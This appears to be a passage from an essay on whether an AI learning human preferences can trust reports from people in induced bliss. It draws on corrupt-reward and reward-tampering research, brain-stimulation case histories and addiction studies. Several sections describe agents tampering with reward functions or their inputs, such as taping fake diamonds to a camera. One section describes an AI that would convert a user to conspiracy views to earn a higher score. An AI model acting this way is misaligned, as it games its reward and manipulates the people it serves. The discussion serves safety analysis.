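Asking more people of the same two kinds would not help, because the theorem depends on the number of states, not the number of people. All the volunteers in bliss count as one observer, however many there are. The earlier calculation of the odds treated the ten volunteers as independent witnesses, but if the stimulation would affect all their reports in the same way, together they give the AI only as much evidence as one witness.

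Treating ordinary life as a state known to be safe may not settle the matter for the AI, because most people in ordinary life have unaltered brains but have never felt anything like the bliss. In the model, an uncorrupted observer gives either the right answer or a blank, so an outsider who wrongly but sincerely guesses that bliss is bad counts as corrupt, even though nothing has interfered with her judgement. If we treat all such guesses as blanks, the volunteers are the only observer of bliss, and one observer is enough only if no state is corrupt.

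A third observer could break the tie. If at most one state is corrupt (q = 1), three observers are more than 2q, so the AI can go with the majority. The obvious candidates are people who have experienced induced bliss and left it. They know something about bliss, and the stimulation no longer affects them when they report.

The theorem assumes only a limit on how many states are corrupt, not that they are corrupted independently. But that limit is believable only if the same cause is unlikely to corrupt two vantage points at once. If whatever distorts reports from inside bliss also distorts those from the third vantage point, then q is 2 and the AI needs five observers.

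Suppose the AI follows the majority verdict on bliss from three vantage points, one of which is the people in bliss, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If the third always agrees with the people in bliss, those two always form the majority, and it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, just as if the AI had asked only the people in bliss. *STAR-GRPO* reaches a similar conclusion about scoring the same answer in more than one form, since the extra score exposes an attack only if it makes the scores disagree.

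A single reliable check can sometimes show whether a reward signal is corrupted. In Nik Khah's game, the player may receive a verified record of the reward from one button press. If it matches the scorekeeper's report for that round, the scorekeeper is honest, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. When Nik Khah gave language models this record, they were good at identifying liars but much worse at recognizing honest scorekeepers. Qwen2.5-72B identified every liar, but it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38 per cent of the time even when nothing in the game had changed. It never made that mistake when the prompt stated the answer.

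The models had to reply with one letter and could not reason in writing first, so the figure may overstate the problem. Even so, it suggests that an AI could err by trusting people too little as well as too much. It might dismiss the volunteers' reports despite good evidence that they were accurate.

### Signs of corruption in the reports themselves

Without a reliable outside observer, the AI could look for reports that do not fit the rest. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this can work if similar states have similar true rewards. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two states and require that

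|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

A corrupt state stands out because its observed reward breaks this rule with many other states. The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break it, marks the worst as corrupt, and continues until the remaining states no longer conflict.

The algorithm was tested on a grid where the true reward fell gradually with distance from a goal worth 10. Two corners showed a reward of 11, but their true reward was 6. A standard learner went to one of these corners and collected 48 units of true reward. A learner using the algorithm collected 64, the maximum possible, but needed nearly twice as many attempts as a learner that could see the true rewards.

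Somebody has to decide on the distances first, which is hard for bliss. A jump from 6 to 10 looks suspicious if bliss is close to ordinary life because the electrode changes activity in only one part of the brain, but the jump is allowed if bliss is far from ordinary life because it changes everything the person feels. The method could also mark bliss as corrupt even if it really is far better than anything else people have experienced.

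Comparisons are another source of evidence. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider corruption that adds the same amount to every rating in a given state. If the stimulation adds two points to all of a volunteer's ratings, she might give bliss a 9 and her former life an 8. Both ratings are too high, but the one-point difference between them is correct. The AI could check for this inflation by asking her to rate things unrelated to bliss, such as a dull film she saw years ago.

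If she now gives the film and everything else a 10, even comparisons between her ratings are useless. It is harder to interpret the ratings of a volunteer who rates the film exactly as she did before but gives bliss a 9. Her judgement may be intact, or the stimulation may have raised only her rating of bliss. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which specifically raise their own ratings. The film test would miss this kind of corruption, which should worry critics of the volunteers most.

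### Altering the judge and deceiving the judge

An electrode and an experience machine could produce equally enthusiastic reports in different ways. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs. An agent can change how the function turns information about the world into a number, or it can leave the function alone and feed it false information.

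They illustrate both with an agent that should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on a square that changes the reward for rocks from negative to positive, and it then collects rocks as well. In the other, it can cover its view with fake diamonds, which they compare to little pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function still counts only diamonds, but it mistakes the fake ones for real ones.

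In human cases, the paper treats electrodes and pleasure-giving drugs as tampering with the reward function, and virtual reality as feeding it false inputs. On this view, Nozick's experience machine belongs with virtual reality, because it deceives people without changing the standards by which they judge.

A woman on the experience machine may tell the AI that her life is wonderful because she believes she has written a great novel. If someone tells her the truth, she can apply her own standards to the facts, and she may change her mind. A volunteer with an electrode already knows where her pleasure comes from, so telling her again would achieve nothing. To learn from her answer, the AI would need to know whether the volunteer still judges by the standards she had before the stimulation.

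An intervention such as a drug could both improve a person's mood and make her forget how much she used to enjoy seeing her friends. Reminding her of those visits might then correct only part of her verdict.

Whether an electrode counts as tampering also depends on how human judgement is supposed to work. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function when it breaks the conditions under which the function is meant to match the intended one. A robot's designers can state those conditions, but stating them for a brain requires taking a position on what is good for people. Most people would say that an antidepressant restores a patient's judgement, while a hedonist might say that an electrode that produces real pleasure doesn't impair it at all.

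### Where the comparison fails

The corrupt-reward model assumes that every state has a true reward, whatever anyone reports. This is reasonable for the house robot, since the floor is clean or dirty regardless of the sensor reading. A verified record is also possible in Nik Khah's game, because a button either gave a point or did not. It is less clear what would count as a verified record of the value of bliss. A brain scan might one day confirm that a volunteer feels pleasure, but it could not show that pleasure is what matters. If, as some theories hold, a person's own endorsement is part of what is good for her, changing her verdict may also change the true reward.

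Carroll and colleagues avoid assuming a single true reward. In their example, Bob's present self values being shown conspiracy material at −100, and his converted self values it at +100. An AI that scores each step by Bob's standards at that moment loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every step after that, so over more than two steps it will always convert him. If it uses his original standards throughout, it will leave him alone. To apply the corrupt-reward model, we would first have to decide which of Bob's standards are correct.

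The model also assumes that the learner always knows what state it is in, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if it does not. An AI might classify all ten volunteers as being in the same state because they have the same electrode at the same setting. But one may feel intense pleasure while another mainly craves more. Some reports could then be accurate and others misleading, and using a single corruption function for "bliss" would hide the difference.

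In the model, corruption depends only on the observer's present state, so the robot's sensor works again once it leaves the shower. But bliss may leave lasting changes in a person's memory, desires or standards, so she may judge differently even after returning to ordinary life. Everitt and colleagues leave corruption that changes over time, and that the agent can influence, for later work.

Later models allow for lasting effects. In the 2021 paper, the reward function at each step depends on the one at the step before, so a change can persist. The simulated world that Uesato and colleagues used stores a reward as the distance between two blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. Bliss could work either way, and the AI could not tell which from a report the volunteer gave during it.

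We could adapt the original model by splitting ordinary life into two states, one for people who have never been in bliss and one for people who have left it. That would give the AI its third vantage point. But if bliss permanently changes how people judge it, those who have left may be wrong for the same reason as those still in it, and the two groups would together outvote those who have never tried it.

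## What people said and did when their brains were stimulated

Doctors have been putting electrodes into patients' brains since the 1950s, and some of those patients controlled the current themselves. They are the nearest real cases to the volunteers, though nobody has yet lived in permanent bliss. The patients were ill, many of the reports concern only one or two people, and for the earliest cases we mostly have the doctor's description of what the patient felt.

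### Heath's patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath ran many of the early experiments at Tulane University. He usually aimed at what he called the septal region, deep in the brain near the midline. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, this region included the septal nuclei, the inner part of the ventral striatum and several neighbouring structures, so two patients with "septal" electrodes may have received the current in quite different places.

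In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two patients who could stimulate themselves. Delgado appears to describe the same patients in more detail in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). One was a man with narcolepsy. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator with buttons for several points in his brain and a counter that recorded every press. He pressed the septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The other patient had epilepsy and also pressed the septal button most. Delgado says that this patient enjoyed it and that it often brought on sexual thoughts.

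Heath concluded that patients will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The button felt good to the man with narcolepsy and greatly relieved his sleepiness, and he may also have kept pressing it in the hope of an orgasm that never came. The counter recorded every press the same way, so a preference learner that had only the counts could not have determined why he pressed.

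Heath's best-known patient was B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) say that he reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation from the stimulation, and that they also observed these states in his behaviour. They then used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual.

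Heath let B-19 have the button for limited periods. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's counts of 1,200, 1,500 and 900 presses on three occasions. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 made the 1,500 presses in a single three-hour session, which averages about one press every seven seconds. He protested each time the researchers took the unit away.

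The experiment was unethical, and some of what made it unethical also weakens it as evidence. B-19 agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana, so his consent was hardly free. He depended on Heath for his treatment and for the button, which gave him reasons to say what Heath wanted to hear. We also have Heath's summary of B-19's feelings ("pleasure, alertness and warmth") instead of B-19's own words.

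In 1963 Heath's group published another such study, of a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers kept changing which electrodes his lever and button activated, to see how this affected his behaviour. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats the study as a clear example of mind control.

### The woman who asked others to take the stimulator away

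*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensation from the body. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but she soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she ran the device continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. Like Heath's patient with narcolepsy, she did not reach orgasm.

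Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes the doctors' account of what followed. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to increase the current, despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time demanded it back after a short break. In the last two years of the account, she also had frequent anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive.

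If the AI counted her turns of the dial, it would conclude that she valued the current more than her family or her health, but it would conclude the opposite from her pleas to have the stimulator taken away. The pleas look more like a considered judgement, since she made them knowing how the current felt and what harm it was doing her. Her demands for the stimulator may have come from craving, or from wanting relief from her chronic pain. Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, a blog post about the case, says that the pain relief had worn off after a few months while her use kept growing, which makes the second explanation less likely.

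The patient's doctors called her response to the current pleasurable, but according to the blog Chemical Mind, she called it "pleasant discomfort". The neuroscientist Kent Berridge told the blog that nobody "would sign up for such an electrode if advertised by her description".

Portenoy and colleagues also tested her during stimulation. Her verbal abilities got worse, her visual and spatial abilities improved, and the left side of her body became weak and numb. So if she described the feeling while she was having it, she did so with weaker verbal abilities than usual. The AI would have this problem with any volunteer whose stimulation impairs speech or verbal reasoning, even if it doesn't affect her feelings or her honesty.

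### How wanting and liking come apart in the brain

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, explains this kind of behaviour by distinguishing two processes that normally occur together. "Wanting", or incentive salience, makes a reward, or anything that signals a reward, attractive and hard to ignore, and it depends on brain systems that use dopamine. "Liking" is the basic pleasure reaction to a reward. He puts both words in quotation marks because he thinks that both processes can happen without any conscious feeling.

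Most of the evidence comes from rats. A rat can't say it enjoys sugar, but it licks its lips and sticks out its tongue when it tastes something sweet, and gapes when it tastes something bitter. Human babies react much the same way. Researchers count these reactions to measure liking, and they measure wanting by how much the rat eats or how hard it works for food.

In *Hedonic hotspots*, Berridge and his co-authors describe experiments on the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain. When they injected an opioid drug into a spot at the back of it, smaller than a cubic millimetre, rats showed about twice as many liking reactions to sugar and also ate more. When they injected the same spot with a drug that blocks the chemical messenger GABA, the rats again ate much more of the same food but showed no extra liking, so this drug increased only how much they wanted it.

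In rats, an opioid injection in part of the nucleus accumbens, which sends signals to the ventral pallidum, increases both liking and eating. When the researchers also blocked opioid signals in the ventral pallidum, the extra liking disappeared, but the rats still ate as much as they had without the block.

A third experiment is closer to the human cases because it used electrodes. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, one of the places where rats will work to receive current. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but apparently not because the current made food taste better. Their reactions to sugar showed no more liking than before, and if anything they gaped more, as though it tasted bitter.

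This suggests how a person could press a button hundreds of times without much pleasure. If the current increases wanting, the person will be drawn to whatever comes with it, most reliably the button and the act of pressing it, so each press makes the next one more attractive. Addictive drugs can separate wanting from liking in people too.

Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach have reread the human cases in this way. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) lists the "pleasure electrodes" among the claims that need reappraisal, and *Hedonic hotspots* sets out the argument in detail. B-19 wanted more stimulation and wanted sex, but nobody recorded him exclaiming with delight. The current never replaced sex or gave him anything like an orgasm. The man with narcolepsy was frustrated that he could never reach orgasm, and said this gave him a "nervous feeling".

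Some patients of the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer showed wanting without bliss. He and his colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens in people with severe depression. One patient noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral. He went to see it the day after the operation. A woman who also reported no immediate change in her depression said she would like to take up bowling again. These patients usually could not tell whether the current was on.

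### Evidence that some electrodes do give pleasure

The rereading of B-19 relies heavily on the lack of any record that he exclaimed with pleasure. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, but we don't know what words B-19 used. Berridge argues elsewhere that people's reports are a poor guide to their emotional reactions. In one experiment he describes, thirsty people drank more after seeing happy faces flashed too quickly to notice, although their ratings of their own mood didn't change. If people can have a positive reaction without reporting it, the lack of recorded exclamations is weak evidence that B-19 felt no pleasure. The rat experiments show that his pressing doesn't establish that he felt pleasure, but they can't show that he felt none.

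Other patients did say that they enjoyed the stimulation. Delgado stimulated the brain of an 11-year-old boy with epilepsy for five seconds at a time, at several points and in an order fixed beforehand. After the first stimulation of one point on the left temporal lobe, the boy, who had been silent for five minutes, said, "You can keep me here longer when you give me these; I like those." He said that he felt good after eight of the sixteen stimulations of that point, and never during the 22 minutes Delgado spent stimulating other points. This difference makes it unlikely that he was just being polite. If he had only wanted more, he could have asked for it without saying that he liked it, although he may not have known the difference between wanting and liking.

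Delgado also describes a group of 65 patients with 643 electrode contacts between them. Doctors sorted the contacts by how the patients responded.

| Response to stimulation | Number of contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
| Good mood, smiling, slight euphoria | 31 |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits, laughing, wanting more | 8 |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 |
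| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction and no wish for more | 3 |
| Unpleasant, including anxiety, sadness and fear | about 200 |

The doctors who sorted the responses may have been too ready to call them pleasant, but they also recorded about 200 unpleasant ones. Strong euphoria was rare, occurring at about one contact in eighty. At three contacts, patients enjoyed the current, felt satisfied and stopped wanting it, which is hard to explain as wanting alone. An AI that judged states by how often people pressed the button would rank these satisfied states low, although they may have been among the most pleasant.

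Berridge and his co-authors accept that a few electrodes may give real pleasure. Their example is a patient who described stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement, as "morphine like" and similar to a sexual climax. But they say that even he may have felt bodily relaxation or sexual sensations without much pleasure. By that standard, it is hard to think of anything a patient could say that would count as evidence of pleasure.

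A smile during stimulation does not prove that a person is happy either. *What's in a "smile?"* describes a patient who became euphoric and smiled with half of her face, on the side opposite the electrode, when doctors stimulated her brain near the nucleus accumbens. Both effects stopped when they switched the current off. The euphoria may well have been real, but people do not normally express happiness with half of their face, so the current probably affected her facial movements as well as her mood.

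Better questions would help more. The researchers who ran the hotspot experiments suggest asking patients how nice the stimulation is, and compared with what. If it makes them want to eat, researchers should also ask whether the food tastes any better. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a questionnaire that asks Parkinson's patients with compulsions about wanting and liking separately. A compulsive gambler, for example, has to say whether he enjoys gambling more than eating his favourite food. Researchers had not yet tested the questionnaire on a large scale, but the AI could put similar questions to the volunteers. If a volunteer would give up almost anything for the next hour of current but enjoys it no more than a good lunch, the AI could learn this from her answers, but not from hearing her call the current "wonderful".

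### The patient who said that the top setting was too much

A later patient could compare several levels of euphoria within a single session. He was a 33-year-old German with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already helped with both. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him each time to rate his happiness and his anxiety from 1 to 10. Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published the case in 2012 under the title *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, and Lone Frank retells it in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*

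| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which put his happiness and his anxiety at roughly normal levels.

The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that a person should leave room for moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in and went home at 3 volts. After a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

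Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors need not go beyond the established therapeutic settings just because a patient asks, just as they don't let patients set their own pacemakers. They saw nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier. But nobody had shown that it benefits them, the surgery is risky and expensive, and a small change in the settings can turn a helpful lift in mood into mania. They refused the patient's request because of what might happen to him at the higher setting, and did not claim that he was wrong about how it felt.

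His remark at 5 volts matters most for the AI. Under the strongest stimulation of the session, he said that the feeling was fantastic but that there was too much of it. His judgement was not stuck at the top reading, as the house robot's sensor was in the shower, so strong induced pleasure doesn't always make people praise everything about their condition.

But his anxiety had also returned at 5 volts, so he may have objected only because part of the experience was unpleasant. At 4 volts he had no anxiety and, as far as we know, no objection. The volunteers' bliss is more like the 4-volt setting, because nothing about it feels bad. His case therefore gives us some reason to trust complaints from people in euphoria, but less reason to trust their lack of complaints.

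His request the next day is also hard to dismiss as a product of euphoria, because he made it at 3 volts, in an ordinary mood. Denys's patient, by contrast, was still in the happy state when she asked to keep it. He also asked for only a little more, although he knew what 4 volts felt like. The woman with the thalamic electrode tampered with her device to get past its limit.

### How the effect varies with site and dose

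Moving the stimulation by half a millimetre can change what a patient reports. In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano stimulated a woman with severe depression in area 25, a small region of cortex that is active in sadness. She felt nothing at the electrode's lowest contact, even at 9 volts. At the next contact, half a millimetre higher, 6 volts brought a sudden feeling of "great, great calm", which she compared to finding the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when they switched off the current. Nautilus reports that patients who felt this immediate lift were likely to improve over the following months, but that the lasting benefit was unrelated to euphoria.

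*The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews surgeons' attempts to treat pain by stimulating the septal region. In one series, weak stimulation relieved pain, and stronger stimulation also brought well-being and relaxation. Another surgeon's patients reported flushing and nausea. Heath found sexual arousal when he stimulated the same region.

In some cases the current changed what patients thought of other people. One of Delgado's patients, a woman of 36, giggled, said she liked the sensation "very much" and finally said she wanted to marry her therapist. She was quite formal with him before and after the stimulation. Another woman, with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, fell in love with two neurologists and went on uncontrolled shopping trips. As the stimulation continued, she became suspicious and hostile and came to believe her sons were plotting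 to take her money. If she had praised the stimulation during the first phase, we would have good reason to doubt her, because her opinions of other things were changing too.

Other patients sounded much more like themselves. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two patients with electrodes in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. One felt as if he were floating over familiar scenery and laughed that he "could do this all day". The other said he felt some euphoria, was "practically normal", and was happier than at any time since the monitoring began. Both were euphoric, but the second could still say how much his mood differed from usual.

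Newer studies try to trace such effects to particular places. In *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), doctors linked a 73-year-old Parkinson's patient's raised mood to current reaching the lower inner part of the left nucleus. For *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation* (2026), Pantis, Togo and colleagues stimulated the middle of the thalamus at 128 sites in 30 people with epilepsy. Rapid pulses changed conscious experience in nearly every case tested. The AI could one day use maps like these to check whether the volunteers' electrodes are in places known to affect mood, craving or speech, but because the maps are based on what people report, it couldn't use them to check whether the reports are right.

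The AI would learn more if the engineers varied the current without telling the volunteers which setting they were on. If a volunteer's opinion of her therapist and her sons stays the same at every setting, and she says when the current is too strong, her judgement has at least not failed entirely. If she rates every setting a 10, including ones that make her heart race, the AI should disregard those ratings.

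## How valuations change with addiction and craving

Most of the evidence from electrode patients consists of what they said and how often they pressed a button. Addiction researchers have asked people to put a price on a drug, with real choices at stake, then asked the same people again in a different state. The prices differ, which is a problem for an AI that infers what people value from their choices.

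### One dose at two prices

In 2007 Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues reported on 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, an opioid that holds off withdrawal and is mildly rewarding but lacks heroin's rush. Over eight weeks the patients chose between various sums of cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine. They made some of these choices just before a scheduled dose, when they were craving, and others just after one.

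Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, reports that craving patients valued an extra dose to be given five days later at a median of $60, compared with $35 for patients who had just had a dose. Craving patients who could have the extra dose immediately valued it at a median of $75.

The gap between $60 and $35 is odd because the patients were pricing the same thing. Their next dose would be overdue in five days, so they could expect to be craving by then, whatever they felt when they set the price. Impatience doesn't explain the gap, since the cash would also have come in five days.

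Craving did make patients more impatient in a companion study by members of the same team, which *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes. Psychologists often measure impatience with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is the present worth of an amount A that arrives after D days. At k = 0.1, $100 in ten days is worth $50 now, and at k = 0.3 it is worth $25. The 13 patients in the companion study had a higher k five days after a dose than two hours after one, for money as well as heroin. Another 13 had started the study but failed their urine tests or dropped out, so the result may not hold for less stable patients.

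Badger and colleagues concluded that people who are not craving underestimate what craving will do to them. If $75 is the right valuation, the patients who had just had a dose undervalued an extra one by $40, and the craving patients by only $15. But $75 measures how strongly a craving patient wants the dose, which may differ from how much good it would do her. She was due a regular dose anyway, and might have regretted paying for a second one as soon as the first took effect. So the satisfied patients may have judged the drug's value correctly even though they misjudged their future desire for it.

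A later experiment tested whether craving makes everything seem more valuable or only some things. The researchers analysed data from 29 of the patients they recruited from a methadone programme. Each patient first rated 40 snacks and consumer goods on how desirable they were and how much they brought heroin or other drugs to mind. The researchers then picked 12 items for each patient, choosing drug-related items that were about as desirable as the rest. The patients bid up to $15 for one, three, five or eight units of each item, once about an hour and a half after taking methadone and once about 25 hours after. At the end of each session, an auction used one randomly chosen bid to decide what the patient took home, so every bid could count.

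On the whole, the patients bid less for the items that reminded them of drugs, as one might expect of people trying to stay off them. The stronger their craving, the smaller this difference became. Craving did not raise their bids for things they merely found desirable, and bad moods did not account for the effect. It also grew with quantity. The researchers fitted each patient's bids to a curve of the form

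v(q) = ω · q^α,

where q is the number of units. Craving raised ω for drug-related items but had no clear effect on α. If it raises ω by 20 per cent, a bid of $2 for one unit becomes $2.40 and a bid of $8 for eight units becomes $9.60.

*Day-to-day fluctuations in craving and the value of drugs and food* found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. For 28 days, 67 people with opioid addiction and 49 others reported on their phones how strongly they wanted food and opioids, and how much they would pay for each. Within each person, the two cravings rose and fell largely independently, and a stronger craving for either one went with a willingness to pay more for it.

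A state can therefore change how much a person values one kind of thing without changing her other values. A craving patient would probably pass the old-film test.

### The high prices came from people who lacked the drug

In these experiments, patients who needed a dose of the drug put almost twice as high a price on it as those who had just taken one. The experiments therefore seem to give less support than they first appear to for the critic of induced bliss, who could argue that if a drug can almost double the price people put on it, an electrode could surely make them overpraise what it does to them.

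The volunteers are more like the patients who had just taken a dose, because they already have what they might otherwise crave. If bliss followed the same pattern, they would offer less for an extra hour of it than they would after a day without it. Even this comparison is loose, because a patient who has just had buprenorphine feels settled, not ecstatic, so neither experiment included anybody in a state like the volunteers'. The prices show that people's valuations depend on the state they are in, but not that pleasure makes people praise things more highly.

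The buprenorphine findings also cast some doubt on outsiders' claim that bliss is worthless. The patients had presumably gone through craving many times, yet they still priced a dose for their next craving as though that craving would be mild. People who have never felt induced bliss have even less experience to draw on when they predict how much they would value it, though their guesses could be too high or too low.

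Craving would matter if the bliss stopped. Suppose the engineers pause the stimulation for a day and a volunteer offers her savings to have it back. She might be missing something good, or she might be in withdrawal, and the AI could not tell which from the size of her offer. An indifferent volunteer would be more informative, since people in withdrawal are seldom indifferent. If the bliss were permanent, the AI would never see either reaction.

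### Working for a drug without feeling it

People sometimes work for a drug that they say does nothing. *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (Lamb, Preston and colleagues, 1991) studied five volunteers who had previously injected heroin. Each weekday, a volunteer could earn one injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times, in 30 sets of 100. The dose stayed the same for a week, then changed.

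The volunteers did not keep working for a placebo. All five worked for doses of 7.5 milligrams or more, and four worked for 3.75 milligrams, although the effects they reported from that dose were no different from the placebo's. Their reports on doses in the middle of the range were inconsistent. At 30 milligrams, the highest dose, the volunteers said they liked the drug and identified it as "dope".

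*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge take both experiments as evidence that people can want a drug without any conscious desire or pleasure. A less dramatic possibility is that the weak doses caused a faint feeling that guided people's choices but that they did not report on a questionnaire. Lamb and colleagues had only five volunteers and relied on rating scales, so they could hardly rule this out. But the cocaine users were wrong about their own behaviour as well as the drug, and a faint feeling explains that less easily.

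Like the electrode cases, these results are a reason for the AI not to rely on choices alone. They give it much less reason to distrust praise. At low doses people reported liking the drug less than their behaviour suggested, and at the highest dose their reports matched their behaviour. The volunteers in bliss are at the high end of the scale, where reports of liking looked most believable.

How hard people work for a drug also depends on the alternatives. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, gave five opioid users one lever for morphine and another for money. The larger the dose, the more the men worked for morphine and the less they worked for money. When the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2 for each completed set of presses, the men worked less for the smallest dose they had kept working for at $1, but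 no less for the largest dose.

### Incentive sensitization and its critics

Robinson and Berridge first proposed incentive sensitization as an explanation of addiction in 1993. It combines three findings: repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to it, this change lasts for months or years after they stop, and dopamine produces wanting rather than liking. If all three are correct, a susceptible person will want the drug more and more, even if she enjoys it no more than she did at first.

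The wanting comes in bursts, mostly when something reminds the person of the drug or signals that it is available. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, feel little craving in the middle of a long flight and more towards landing.

Part of the evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. They never ate or drank on their own, but still licked their lips normally when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, who are also low on dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

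Some Parkinson's patients also come to want their medicine too much. L-dopa, a standard treatment, raises dopamine, and these patients take far more of it than their doctors prescribe and visit several neurologists to get it. They don't like it more than other patients do. In one brain-scanning study, patients who released more dopamine after taking L-dopa also reported more compulsive wanting, but their ratings of liking were not related to dopamine release. The patients could evidently report wanting and liking separately when asked about both.

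Some of these patients still want L-dopa, or want it even more, just after taking it. This is an exception to the pattern in the pricing studies, so a volunteer in bliss could crave more bliss while she has it. Her report that it feels good could still be accurate. People who developed an alcohol disorder over a ten-year study reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady, so one who praised the taste of the first drink might have been telling the truth.

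George Koob and others dispute the theory, arguing that addicted people mainly take drugs to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but reply that withdrawal from cocaine can be mild and short, and that people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. Other researchers describe addiction as an automatic habit. Robinson and Berridge answer that people who must find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price every day are solving new problems, which they can't do by habit.

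Another critic argued that the theory requires liking to decline as addiction develops, and that the few human studies of this find no decline. Robinson and Berridge accept the evidence but say the theory requires only that wanting increase. They take some blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed a decline in liking.

They are reviewing their own theory, and some of their most striking evidence comes from rodents. In one experiment, stimulating the amygdala made rats return repeatedly to a rod that gave them painful shocks. This shows that a brain can be made to want something painful, but they suggest that human addicts want something they don't like at all only in a few extreme cases. They also limit the theory to vulnerable people. Between 25 and 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

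If Koob is right that people crave drugs mainly to escape distress, a supply that never runs out should remove most of the craving, and something else, such as pleasure, would have to explain why the volunteers want to continue. If sensitization causes the craving, a constant supply might not remove it. But sensitization comes from intermittent use, so it is uncertain whether the theory applies to permanent bliss.

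### Whether an addicted person's choices show what is good for her

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that a person can become addicted as part of a sensible plan. In their model, her well-being at any moment, u(c, S), depends on how much of the drug she takes now, c, and on a stock S that builds up from what she took before. For a harmful drug, a larger stock makes her worse off overall but makes the next dose more valuable to her. She foresees all this and chooses the plan that maximises

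∫ e^(−σt) u(c(t), S(t)) dt,

where σ is the rate at which she discounts the future.

Suppose a year without the drug is worth 6 to someone who has never taken it, and her first year with it is worth 10. After that, a year with the drug is worth 5 and a year without it only 2, because she would miss it. Starting gains her 4 in the first year and loses her 1 in every later year. If she has a long life ahead and gives each year less than 80 per cent of the weight she gives the year before, starting is the better plan by her own standards.

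An AI that met her in the third year would see her take the drug at every opportunity. It could correctly infer that taking the drug (5) is now better for her than going without it (2), but it could not learn from her choices that she would have had a 6 if she had never started. It would therefore be making a mistake if it recommended the drug to her sister.

The model requires her to know these numbers in advance. Fehr and Zych (1998) point out that supporters of rational addiction believe people mostly know their own preferences, while opponents think people know them very incompletely. Fehr and Zych avoided this disagreement in their experiment by giving people artificial preferences and telling them exactly what these were. Nobody could have done the same for the ten volunteers, who had never felt anything like the bliss when they agreed to try it.

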